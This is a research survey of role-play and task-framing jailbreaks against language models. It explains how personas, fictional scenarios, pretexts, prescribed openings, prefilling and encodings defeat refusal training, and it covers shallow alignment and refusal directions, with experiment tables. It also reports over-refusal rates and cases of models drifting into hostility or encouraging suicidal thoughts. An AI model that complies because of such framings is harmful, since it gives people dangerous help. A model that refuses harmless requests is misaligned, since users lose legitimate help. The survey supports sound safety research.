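# Jailbreaks of language models through role-play and task framing, and what the first tokens of the answer reveal

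## What role-play and task-framing jailbreaks are

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks leave the harmful request almost unchanged and add text around it. The added text may give the model a character to play, set the request inside a story, or present it as a task such as translating a passage or filling in a form. A model that refuses the request on its own may answer it when it is framed this way. Researchers have studied these framings since 2022, partly because anyone who can write a paragraph can try them, and partly because experimenters can add or remove parts of a framing one at a time and see how refusal changes. Much of this research concerns the last few tokens the model reads before it answers and the first few it writes.

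### How a chat model produces an answer

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the model generates an end marker or reaches a length limit. *ChatBug* (2024) describes this loop as background to its study of chat formats. Each step depends on all the preceding text, including what the model has just written, so an answer that opens with "I cannot" tends to continue as a refusal. Such an opening is called a refusal prefix.

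A chat also reaches the model as one long token sequence, as Hugging Face's programming guide *Chat templates* explains. A chat template turns the messages into that sequence and inserts control tokens that mark whether each turn belongs to the system (standing instructions from the developer), the user or the assistant. The template usually adds a few fixed tokens at the end, called assistant-start tokens, to open the assistant's turn. Without them, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. A few templates have no assistant-start tokens, so the answer directly follows the marker that closes the user's turn.

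The assistant-start tokens are the same for every request, so they are a convenient place to compare two prompts. If the model's internal state there differs, the difference comes from the text before those tokens.

A developer can also write the first tokens of the answer and let the model continue from there, which is known as prefilling. Hugging Face recommends it for harmless purposes, such as making sure a reply in a data format starts correctly. Prefilling requires being able to write in the assistant's turn, which users of an ordinary chat window cannot do.

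Reasoning models write a reasoning trace before the final answer, so their "first tokens" can mean the start of the trace or the start of the answer, and the two may behave differently. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses a format in which one marker opens the trace immediately after the assistant-start tokens and another separates the trace from the answer.

### How training teaches refusal

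Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a base model, which does little besides continue documents. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares a base model with one trained further, using an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, gave the name and then continued with loosely related web text. The further-trained model, Tülu 3 405B, gave the name and the dates of the presidency, then stopped. Refusal also comes mostly from training after pretraining.

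In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests with model answers and adjust the model so that it gives those answers a higher probability. For a request x and a target answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, training minimises

−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability the model assigns to each token given the request and the answer so far. To teach refusal, developers include harmful requests whose target answer is a refusal. They do not need many. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), relying on earlier experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, notes that about 5% of such pairs in the training data is often enough for safe responses to roughly 95% of toxic prompts.

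Preference training works on whole answers. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. In the classic version, a separate reward model learns to give each answer a score r, so that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then shifts the chat model towards high-scoring answers. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and learns directly from the pairs. Lambert points out that preference training, unlike supervised training, also supplies examples of what to avoid.

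In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) applied supervised training and then preference training to several open models and measured the effect on refusal. Before this training, the instruction-tuned Olmo-3-7B answered 21.5% of a multilingual set of harmful requests. Supervised training cut this to 4.3%, but refusals of closely similar harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 28.4%. Preference training then lowered the two figures to 2.9% and 19.8%. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and it has a long history in chat models. Lambert reproduces an early case in which a model declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, the ordinary term for stopping a program.

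*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared supervised training, supervised training on written-out safety reasoning, and preference training in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. It found that the training method changed how the models compute refusal internally, independently of the training data. A mechanism found in one model may therefore be missing from another. The title refers to safety training that mainly changes the first few tokens of the answer. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) describes this pattern as a learned shortcut.

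### Wrappers and their parts

Some papers define "jailbreak" more broadly than others. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) applies the term to any malicious text meant to make a model depart from its developer's intentions. Under this definition, a user who gets an English-to-Spanish translation tool to produce Hindi has jailbroken it. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the term only for prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards and obtain harmful content. Research on refusal generally uses this narrower definition.

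*Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) divides a jailbreak prompt into the harmful request, the text before it and the text after it. A wrapper is the text placed around the request to change how the model treats it. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) further divides role-play wrappers into a persona, a scenario, and a closing part that contains the task, rules and output instructions. Each of these three parts can be present or absent, which gives eight versions of a prompt, from the bare request to the request with its full wrapper. The wording of the parts that remain doesn't change.

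For example, a user might ask for a forged doctor's note to excuse a day off work, which is a mildly harmful request. The table describes how common kinds of framing change this request.

| Framing | What happens to the request |
|---|---|
| Persona | The model receives a character, such as a clerk in a disreputable clinic, and the user puts the request to the character |
| Fictional scenario | The note becomes a prop in a story, and the user asks for its text |
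| Professional pretext | The user claims a job that would explain the request, such as teaching personnel staff to spot forgeries |
| Task | The note arrives as material to work on, for instance a half-written document to complete or a text to translate |
| Output format | The request stays as it was, but the user demands a form with named fields or prescribes the opening words |

Role-play framing covers wrappers that use a persona, a scenario or both. It includes professional pretexts, which are scenarios about the user. Task framing covers the last two rows of the table. Telling the model which words to start with has a similar aim to prefilling, but it is still an instruction in the user's message, so the model can decline to follow it.

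People combine these techniques freely. For *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) had 48 students attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian-English model, and labelled the techniques used in 1,364 conversations. Personas, fictional settings and innocent pretexts, which they count as one family, appeared in 51% of the conversations. They succeeded in 15.1% of those, compared with 6.4% for requests that used no technique. Attempts that planted a prefix, often by telling the model how to begin its answer, succeeded 31.1% of the time, but that figure is based on only 19 successes. These percentages are a poor basis for ranking techniques because the students chose their own methods, often used several at once, and had some assignments, such as extracting a secret word, that had little to do with harmful content.

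### Visible and hidden requests

The role-play wrappers of Chowdhury and colleagues leave the harmful request in plain words. Rao and colleagues describe wrappers that disguise it with altered spelling, foreign scripts or encodings such as Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits. Giarrusso and colleagues describe two other disguises, which are splitting the request into fragments for the model to reassemble and writing it in a language with little training data.

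If a model answers an encoded request, it may not have recognised the content as harmful in that form. That explanation is much weaker when the request appears in plain English inside a role-play or task wrapper and the model has just refused the same words without the wrapper. A request in plain English is also easier to study, because a researcher can compare the model's internal state on the same words with and without the wrapper.

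Some task framings, such as a demand for a particular output format or a plain translation task, leave the request readable, while others hide it, such as a puzzle whose solution spells out the request. Experiments on "task framing" may therefore test quite different things.

Other jailbreaks use machine-optimised suffixes. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, appends a string to the request and repeatedly replaces tokens in it, using the model's gradients to find changes that make a harmful answer more likely. Hu and colleagues ran it for 2,000 steps with 60-token suffixes. The request remains visible here too, but the suffix usually reads as gibberish, so it cannot persuade or set a scene in any ordinary sense. A role-play wrapper uses text that a person can understand, and people can write one without access to the model's internals.

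### Early history

Fortune (2023) traces the term "jailbreak" to getting around the restrictions on devices such as iPhones. The best-known early wrapper was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a persona supposedly free of ChatGPT's rules. Its creator, an electrical engineering student, told Business Insider that the original prompt, posted on Reddit in December 2022, took about an hour to write and that the persona was meant to be neutral, unlike the deliberately "evil" versions other users were making. By February 2023 the national press was covering DAN, as in The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023), and users were releasing new versions as OpenAI blocked old ones. Vice dates DAN 5.0 to 4 February and two successors to 7 February. Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users had shared by the end of 2023. Researchers soon automated the writing of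 these prompts. AutoDAN refines readable templates by search, and GUARD, from 2024, assigns roles to several language models that write role-play prompts together. By 2026 Neuwinger and colleagues had applied ten ready-made wrappers from PyRIT, a toolkit for testing AI systems, in dozens of languages.

### How researchers measure the effect

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge scores as answered harmfully. The judge is normally another language model with written criteria, since people cannot read tens of thousands of answers. The criteria matter because a model may stop refusing and still produce nothing useful. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) instructs graders not to reward general, harmless information and to mark down garbled attempts at an encoded answer. Chowdhury and colleagues label refusals, harmful answers and everything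 else separately, so a fall in refusals does not automatically count as a rise in harm. The rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, because ten wrappers together will break more requests than any one of them alone.

A model can have a low attack success rate because it reacts to the jailbreak wrapper rather than to the harm in the request. Neuwinger and colleagues measured success rates of 31.8% for Apertus-8B and less than 0.1% for Qwen3.5-27B on requests in jailbreak wrappers. But Qwen also refused 31.1% of harmless requests in such wrappers, compared with 3.5% without them, so a reaction to the wrapper may explain part of its resistance. Human experts agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked in this dataset, so the true over-refusal rate may be lower, but the gap between 3.5% and 31.1% is still large.

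Researchers separate the two reactions by using matched benign requests, which keep the topic, form and wrapper of a harmful request and replace only its harmful aim. For the doctor's note, the benign request might ask for a blank template that a real clinic could use.

Other tools look inside the model. A model is a stack of layers, and after each layer every token has a hidden state, a vector of typically several thousand numbers. A probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states to predict a property, such as whether the model will refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that hidden states at the tokens of the assistant header separate harmful from harmless cases well, often best at the token that names the assistant's role. A successful probe shows that the information is present in those hidden states, but not that the model uses it.

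For that, researchers change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes. They first need a direction, often the average hidden state for harmful requests minus the average for matched benign ones, at the same layer and the same tokens. A refusal direction is one along which movement makes refusal more or less likely. If h is a hidden state and v a direction, Chowdhury and colleagues use two basic edits:

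- adding the direction, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength;
- removing it, so that h becomes h − α(h·v)v, where v has length one and h·v measures how far h extends along it.

The model then generates its answer from the edited state. If refusals return or disappear while the prompt stays the same, the edit caused the change.

Detectors, including probes, give each case a score, and studies often summarise their quality by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case, such as a prompt that leads to an unsafe answer, above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on an alarm threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare, but it does not account for how rare positives are in use. If one prompt in a thousand leads to an unsafe answer, a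 detector that catches 90% of those prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about eleven false alarms for every correct one.

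## Theoretical explanations of why framing defeats refusal

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for why framing can turn a refusal into an answer. They concern the aims that training sets for a model, the character the model is playing, the part of the answer that safety training changes, and how the model connects recognising harm with refusing. Several can hold for the same jailbreak.

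### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training, one of which is competing objectives. A chat model learns to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and the framing of a request can make the first two conflict with the third. For example, if a user tells the model to open with cheerful agreement, training favours obeying because the instruction looks harmless. After that opening, a refusal would be an unlikely continuation in the pretraining text. Wei and colleagues put DAN in this category because it combines detailed instructions for playing the character with a prescribed opening.

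The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to handle a kind of input without having learned to refuse harmful requests written that way. Base64 is their clearest example. Their other examples include two task framings, which ask for an unusual output format or for an article in the style of a particular website.

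They tested these ideas by changing one part of a wrapper at a time. GPT-4 answered one of 32 harmful requests when they stood alone, seven when the user prescribed an agreeable opening, and two when the prescribed opening was a plain greeting. It answered eight when given rules against typical refusal phrases, and none when those rules were reversed. When the requests were encoded in Base64, GPT-4 gave harmful answers about a third of the time, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them. This difference fits mismatched generalisation, which predicts new weaknesses as models learn to read more kinds of input.

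Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play, resisted every role-play attack, including one that worked on GPT-4 for three quarters of the requests. It also refused a harmless control request when it was placed in the same role-play prompts. For each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one attack that didn't use role-play still succeeded against it. Wei and colleagues concluded that neither targeted training nor larger models would solve the problem. The usual reinforcement learning objective penalises departures from the base model, so some conflict with safety remains however large the model is.

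*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) proposes a mechanism for mismatched generalisation. Safety data often pairs words such as "exploit" with refusals, and a model can learn this cue before it learns what makes a request harmful. Once the cue predicts the refusals well, the training signal is too weak to teach the harder distinction. This would explain why models refuse some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. The mathematical support is a heuristic analysis of a simplified model. The mechanism is a less convincing explanation for role-play jailbreaks, because the alarming words usually stay in the prompt.

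The competing-objectives explanation would be weakened if wrappers worked equally well without the instructions that conflict with refusing. If mismatched generalisation is the cause, safety training on a kind of wrapper should restore refusal there, so continued failure after plenty of such training would count against that explanation. The two are hard to separate in practice. Wei and colleagues attribute the effect of banning long words to competing objectives and that of requiring JSON to mismatched generalisation, although both instructions concern the form of the answer. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model resists individually. But combining them also adds instructions that compete with refusal, so a success fits both explanations.

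Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' weights or training data, so they described their evidence as "indirect confirmation". Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two explanations a prominent hypothesis and said the causes were not sufficiently understood.

### The model as a player of characters

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) starts from how a base model continues a dialogue. The opening text describes a helpful assistant, so the most plausible continuation is what such a character would say. The user's messages then extend or overwrite that description, which can change the character the model plays. The novels, screenplays and interviews in its training data supply many other characters.

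Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improvising actor who never settles on one character. A model asked to think of an object for a game of twenty questions usually hasn't picked one, so if the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies. Similarly, the model keeps a range of possible characters open and narrows it as the conversation goes on. On this view, a jailbreak shows that the range includes unpleasant characters. It doesn't expose a true self behind the assistant, because there is none. Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about base models and took no position on whether a model has explicit internal representations of characters.

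Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this picture into mathematics. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one, and α the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. After a prompt s, its weight becomes

αP₋(s) / [αP₋(s) + (1 − α)P₊(s)].

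A prompt that is more typical of the ill-behaved component therefore raises that component's weight. Suppose α is 0.001 and the prompt has five sentences, each four times as likely under P₋ as under P₊. Together they multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024, from 0.001/0.999 to about 1.025. The weight is then 1.025/2.025, or about 0.51. Five more such sentences raise it to 0.999. If better training had cut α to one in a million, ten such sentences would still raise the weight to 0.51.

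The main theorem generalises this. Behaviour gets a score from −1 to 1, and β is a lower bound on the average log ratio by which each sentence drawn from P₋ favours P₋ over P₊. A prompt of (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences can then push the model's average score to within ε of the ceiling for the ill-behaved component. The required length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. The theorem does not apply if training removes the behaviour altogether, making α zero.

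Nobody can extract such components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to show the negative side of agreeableness and used it as a stand-in for P₋. When they fed the copy's sentences to the original model, its behaviour turned negative after about three sentences, close to the theory's estimate. A standard protective prompt delayed this by about one sentence. They also estimated β to be five times as high for the chat model as for the base model. They conjecture that preference training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to trigger.

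These prompts are sample text from the ill-behaved component, whereas a role-play wrapper often only describes a character. The theorem shows that some effective prompt exists but doesn't explain why a particular persona works. It also scores one sentence at a time, so it provides little information about long answers.

The character account predicts that more text in character produces more compliance, and that the character's other traits appear alongside the compliance. If a role-play prompt worked just as well without its persona, or with an unrelated one, that would be evidence against the account. Task framing is hard for the account to explain because a prompt that demands named fields introduces no obvious character. One could count someone filling in a form as a character, but then the account would fit almost any result.

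Recent work further supports the idea for trained chat models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that training after pretraining refines one character, the Assistant. They cite experiments in which models trained to write insecure code became hostile in unrelated conversations. The effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because the same output no longer implied a malicious character. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that fine-tuning on third-person stories could transfer traits of their human characters to the Assistant.

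*The Assistant Axis* (2026) looks for a direction in a model's hidden states that represents the Assistant character. In a conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from that character and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the hidden state within a range along that direction reduced the harm. This case is closer to a jailbreak than the fine-tuning results are, but the drift came from an emotional conversation, not a role-play wrapper. Marks and colleagues themselves are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains.

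*Blind Compliance* (2026) links the use of characters to competing objectives. It argues that training on user ratings makes models especially vulnerable to persona jailbreaks that use coercive control. It also argues that analysing single prompts misses the relationship the user and model have already established. If the paper is right, models trained without preference data should resist persona jailbreaks better.

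### Shallow alignment

The third explanation is that safety training mainly affects the opening of the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, prefilled the answers of base models, which had no safety training, with refusal prefixes. With the most effective prefix, the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. Base models have already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training can succeed by making a refusal's opening more likely without changing what follows it.

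Supervised training allows this shortcut because its loss is a sum over tokens. If the model gives a target token probability p, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's score is p − 1. This is −0.98 for an unfamiliar opening token with p = 0.02 and −0.05 for a later token with p = 0.95, so most of the learning happens at the start. The training data doesn't correct this imbalance, since people rarely write examples that start helping with a harmful request and then refuse.

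Preference training has a similar gap. Direct preference optimisation compares the log probabilities of two whole answers. Each is a sum over tokens, so a large enough change in the probabilities of the opening tokens can satisfy the training objective by itself. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it generates itself. Once nearly all its answers to harmful requests open with a refusal, it almost never generates a harmful opening and gets little practice in recovering from one.

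Simple arithmetic shows the consequence. Let r be the chance of a refusal opening, u₁ the chance of an unsafe answer after a refusal opening, and u₂ the chance after any other opening. Then

P(unsafe) = r·u₁ + (1 − r)·u₂.

If, for illustration, u₁ = 0.01, u₂ = 0.9 and r = 0.98, the total probability of an unsafe answer is 0.0098 + 0.018, or about 3%. A wrapper that lowers r to 0.10 raises the total to 0.001 + 0.81, or about 81%, even though the model behaves the same way after each kind of opening. If training had also taught the model to recover after a compliant opening, so that u₂ was 0.2, the same wrapper would produce unsafe answers about 18% of the time.

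Two papers prove versions of the training argument. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, shows that the training gradient at a token position equals the covariance between the expected harm, given the answer so far, and the gradient of that token's log probability. Once the earlier text has settled whether the answer is harmful, later tokens don't change the expected harm, so the gradient at their positions is zero. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, derive a related result for supervised training and direct preference optimisation. They assume that, after the first few tokens, the base model gives each next token of the training answer a probability close to 1. In their measurements on two Llama models, this probability rose quickly but levelled off around 0.5, which they call a soft version of the assumption. At 0.5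 the derivative above is still −0.5, so learning at later positions should weaken but not disappear. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the pattern to gradients that concentrate at early positions and a signal that decays at later ones.

Shallow alignment predicts that wrappers work mainly by lowering r, and that forcing a refusal opening restores safety. Frequent harmful answers after a refusal opening would count against it, as would a model that reliably recovered from bad openings but still complied with harmful requests framed as role-play. The account describes what follows once the refusal opening is gone, but it doesn't explain why a story or a form makes that opening less likely, so it has to be combined with one of the other explanations.

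Lyu and colleagues found that harmful answers can follow a refusal opening. They cut off a long refusal, inserted a short harmful passage and let the model continue, which produced harmful answers more than 75% of the time on two chat models. Extra training on recovery from harmful openings reduced the success rate of 25-token prefilling to 3.8%, but insertions of the same length still succeeded 18.4% of the time. Training on insertions at varied positions cut the insertion success rate to 2.7%. They conclude that a model must learn to break off a harmful continuation wherever it begins. Wei and colleagues describe an early jailbreak that used a similar structure through the prompt alone, by asking for a lecture on content rules before the harmful part. Such a wrapper raises u₁ and can leave r high.

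Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, argue from causal interventions that the shallowness lies instead in how models reason. In their account, models fall for disguised intent because they reject harmful prompts without reasoning deeply about them. If they are right, a model whose refusals hold for hundreds of tokens could still fail to start refusing when the harm is well disguised. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against concluding from the evidence that training after pretraining changes only style, and against applying the evidence to untested models.

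*ShallowDefend* (2026) argues that determining safety early in the answer need not be a flaw. Its method replaces the fragile refusal prefix with a written assessment and decision that control the rest of the answer. Overwriting the decision could still make the reply safer or less safe, so the start of the answer still influenced what followed, although training also made the reply itself harder to steer.

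### Harm recognition and refusal as separate computations

A model might recognise that a request is harmful and still not refuse it, if recognition and refusal are separate computations. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness and refusal correspond to different directions in a model's hidden states. Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction can make the model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without changing how harmful the model judges the instruction to be. The separation would also explain some over-refusal, where a model refuses a request that it internally represents as harmless.

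Chowdhury and colleagues apply the idea to role-play and call the proposed link between harm recognition and refusal a "safety relay". They propose that the wrapper leaves the harm signal strong at the request but weakens its effect where the answer begins. This could explain the fall in r, which shallow alignment leaves unexplained.

The account predicts that the harm signal at the request persists when a wrapper succeeds, and that restoring the refusal signal brings refusals back. It would fail for any jailbreak that removed both signals, which is plausible because *HARC* (2026) finds that jailbreaks suppress both the harm and refusal directions before the answer starts. The two directions diverge only in certain layers, most of all in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. In *Knowing without Acting* (2026), strengthening harm recognition could leave refusal unchanged, but in Qwen2.5 and Mistral,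 inducing a harmful reading led to refusal more than 93% of the time. How separate the two computations are therefore seems to depend on the model.

Experiments that restore refusal also need careful controls. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of prefilling, found that replacing the whole hidden state restored refusal every time. A replacement taken from a benign case did the same, which suggests that the effect came from general disruption. The harm direction itself had a real but partial effect.

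A rougher, behavioural test is to ask the model whether an action is harmful and then see whether it carries it out. *SEAM* (2026) did this with agents that operate a computer, in tasks where the harm became clear only by combining facts from different screens. The agents carried out 18–51% of the harms, although when asked separately they said to stop in 81–89% of those cases. Agents running without a reasoning trace judged less well, saying to stop on 62–73% of harmful tasks but also on 38–44% of matched harmless ones. For those agents, weak recognition of harm explains part of the failure. The tasks contained no role-play, and a correct answer to a direct question doesn't show that the model made the same judgment while acting.

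*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats shallow token depth and a fragile internal refusal mechanism as separate weaknesses. An attacker can exploit the first by prefilling the answer and the second by removing the refusal direction. The paper reports that existing defences, including some of the strongest, remained easy to bypass with these attacks. A role-play wrapper uses neither method, so it has to weaken refusal in some other way.

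## Controlled experiments on role-play

Chowdhury and colleagues tested role-play by adding and removing the persona, scenario and closing instructions in four wrappers while leaving the harmful request unchanged. *Knowing-but-Doing* (Qin, Lian and colleagues, 2026) instead varied how virtuous the persona was.

### Refusal with and without a wrapper

Chowdhury and colleagues took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, two standard collections, and wrote a matched benign request for each. They placed both versions in four wrappers of their own, which present the request as part of an academic threat analysis, a military intelligence briefing, a security team's simulated attack or a historical case study. All four are professional pretexts, so the results provide little information about unrestricted personas such as DAN.

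The experiments tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off. Without a wrapper, the models refused 41.0–99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and the collection of requests. With a wrapper, they refused 0–10.4%, averaged over the four wrappers. Qwen3's refusal rate fell the most, from 99.4% to zero on AdvBench. No model refused more than 1.5% of requests with the academic wrapper, but every model except Qwen3 refused 12.7–21.0% with the historical one.

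In this comparison, the unwrapped prompts for Llama and the two Qwen models included a short system message describing a helpful assistant, but the wrapped prompts did not. Gemma's chat template doesn't accept system messages, so its prompts differed only in the wrapper, and its refusal rate on AdvBench still fell from 52.7% to 4.2%. In a later experiment by the same team, which used the same system-message setting throughout, the average refusal rate for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 fell from 78.0% to 4.4%. The missing system message therefore probably explains little of the effect.

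The low starting figures for Gemma are less reliable. The first experiment counted refusals by searching for typical phrases. The later one used a language model as judge and found that Gemma refused 98.8% of about half of the same AdvBench requests. For both figures to be right, Gemma would have had to refuse only about 8% of the other half. The phrase search probably missed many refusals, which would make Gemma's real drop larger than reported.

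With the simulated-attack wrapper, the larger Llama-3.1-70B still refused 64.8% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 8.5% for the 8B version, though the 70B model's rate of harmful answers rose from 2.5% to 34.2%. Chowdhury and colleagues also tested automatically generated role-play prompts modelled on GUARD. At least one of three such prompts turned a refusal into a harmful answer for 46–62% of 50 requests, depending on the model, so the effect is not limited to the four wrappers they wrote themselves.

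### Persona, scenario and closing instructions

To separate the effects of a wrapper's parts, Chowdhury and colleagues tested all eight combinations of them on 257 AdvBench and 200 HarmBench requests. The persona part includes an assignment, and the scenario part puts the request in quotation marks. The table gives the average results for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, in percent.

| Parts around the request | Harmful answer | Refusal | Other |
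|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 78.0 | 8.1 |
| Persona | 17.7 | 73.3 | 9.0 |
| Scenario | 19.3 | 64.0 | 16.7 |
| Instructions | 26.4 | 64.6 | 9.0 |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5 | 23.6 | 25.8 |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9 | 40.3 | 8.8 |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| All three | 80.2 | 4.4 | 15.4 |

Each part has a small effect by itself. The persona adds 3.7 percentage points to the rate of harmful answers, the scenario 5.4, and the instructions 12.5. If these effects added up, the full wrapper would produce 13.9 + 3.7 + 5.4 + 12.5 = 35.5% harmful answers, less than half of the observed 80.2%.

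The difference comes from interactions, meaning that the effect of one part depends on which others are present. Without a persona or instructions, adding the scenario raises the rate of harmful answers by 5.4 points, from 13.9% to 19.3%. With the instructions, adding it raises the rate by 39.4 points, from 26.4% to 65.8%. The interaction is the gap between these two gains, 34.0 points.

The figures are similar when Qwen3 is included. Across all four models, adding the scenario to the instructions raises harmful answers by 38.4 points, adding the instructions to the scenario raises them by 53.7, and adding the persona to both raises them by 12.4. The interaction between scenario and instructions for these models is 35.0 points without a persona and −9.2 with one.

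The parts still work when there is a persona, despite the negative figure. In the table, the scenario adds 32.8 points to the persona alone and 29.3 points to the persona with instructions. The persona seems to provide some of the context that the scenario and instructions otherwise provide for each other, and there is less room for increases near the top of the scale. For the same reason, the 12.4 points understate what a persona can do. Adding one to the scenario alone raises harmful answers by 31.2 points.

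These results partly support both the competing-objectives and the character explanations. Removing the wrapper's closing instructions lowers the rate of harmful answers from 80.2% to 50.5%. The competing-objectives explanation predicts this drop, but half the requests still succeed without any explicit instructions about the output. Removing the persona lowers the rate only to 65.8%. The character explanation does not easily account for this, although a request for a security report may suggest a professional author without naming one.

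The instructions also affect what the model says when it doesn't refuse. The model refuses almost equally often when a prompt combines a persona with a scenario (23.6%) and when it combines a scenario with instructions (23.7%), but the share of harmful answers is 15 percentage points higher with the second combination. Without instructions, more of the non-refusals contain nothing the judge considers concrete help.

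Small changes in wording can matter as much as adding or removing a whole part of the prompt. In a follow-up with 32 requests, Chowdhury and colleagues changed only the scenario sentence in Llama's prompts. Llama refused every request when the sentence asked how to carry out an activity, but gave harmful answers to 53.1–81.2% when the sentence asked for an analysis of the same activity. The average effect of a "scenario" therefore depends heavily on which scenarios the experimenters wrote.

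Another limitation is that the judge marked 9,302 of the 58,496 answers as uncertain. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated what would happen if all of these labels, and all the labels in the "other" category, were wrong in the way that most weakened the results. The scenario's gain would shrink from 38.4 points to 9.9, and the instructions' gain from 53.7 to 17.9. The persona's gain and both interactions could change sign. Such one-sided errors are unlikely, but the calculation shows that the two large gains are more secure than the other three results.

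### Virtuous and villainous characters

The professional personas in these wrappers are morally neutral at most. Qin and colleagues used 80 fictional characters, 20 at each of four moral levels: paragons, flawed but good characters, egoists and villains. Software matched each character with five suitable tasks from a pool of 60 harmful ones, and people checked the resulting 400 cases for plausibility. Eight models received each task alone, with the persona, and with both the persona and a scene rewritten to suit the persona while keeping the harmful goal.

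Qwen3-32b complied with 58% of the tasks when it received them alone. This baseline is high, probably because the tasks already use persuasion techniques such as appeals to authority. A paragon persona lowered the rate to 40%, and a villain persona raised it to 90%. Rewriting the scene lowered the rate further to 16% with the paragon persona, but only from 90% to 86% with the villain persona.

The next table gives the attack success rates for all eight models with rewritten scenes, in percent.

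| Model | Task alone | Paragon | Flawed but good | Egoist | Villain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 31.6 | 21.0 | 33.0 | 84.8 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 46.1 | 16.0 | 27.0 | 78.0 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-32b | 57.9 | 16.0 | 27.0 | 83.7 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-8b | 48.7 | 14.0 | 27.3 | 70.7 | 73.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 55.7 | 18.5 | 35.4 | 76.1 | 57.4 |
| Doubao-1.5-pro-Character | 61.8 | 25.0 | 36.0 | 63.3 | 76.5 |
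| CoSER-8B | 3.9 | 12.0 | 17.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.5 | 8.1 | 3.1 | 15.0 | 4.0 |

A paragon persona reduced compliance in every model except CoSER-8B, which was trained for role-play. This supports the character explanation better than the component experiment does. Paragon and villain prompts have the same form and both ask the model to stay in character, so the extra text alone cannot explain why one lowers compliance and the other raises it. But competing objectives can also explain this result if staying in character only conflicts with refusing when the character would go along with the request.

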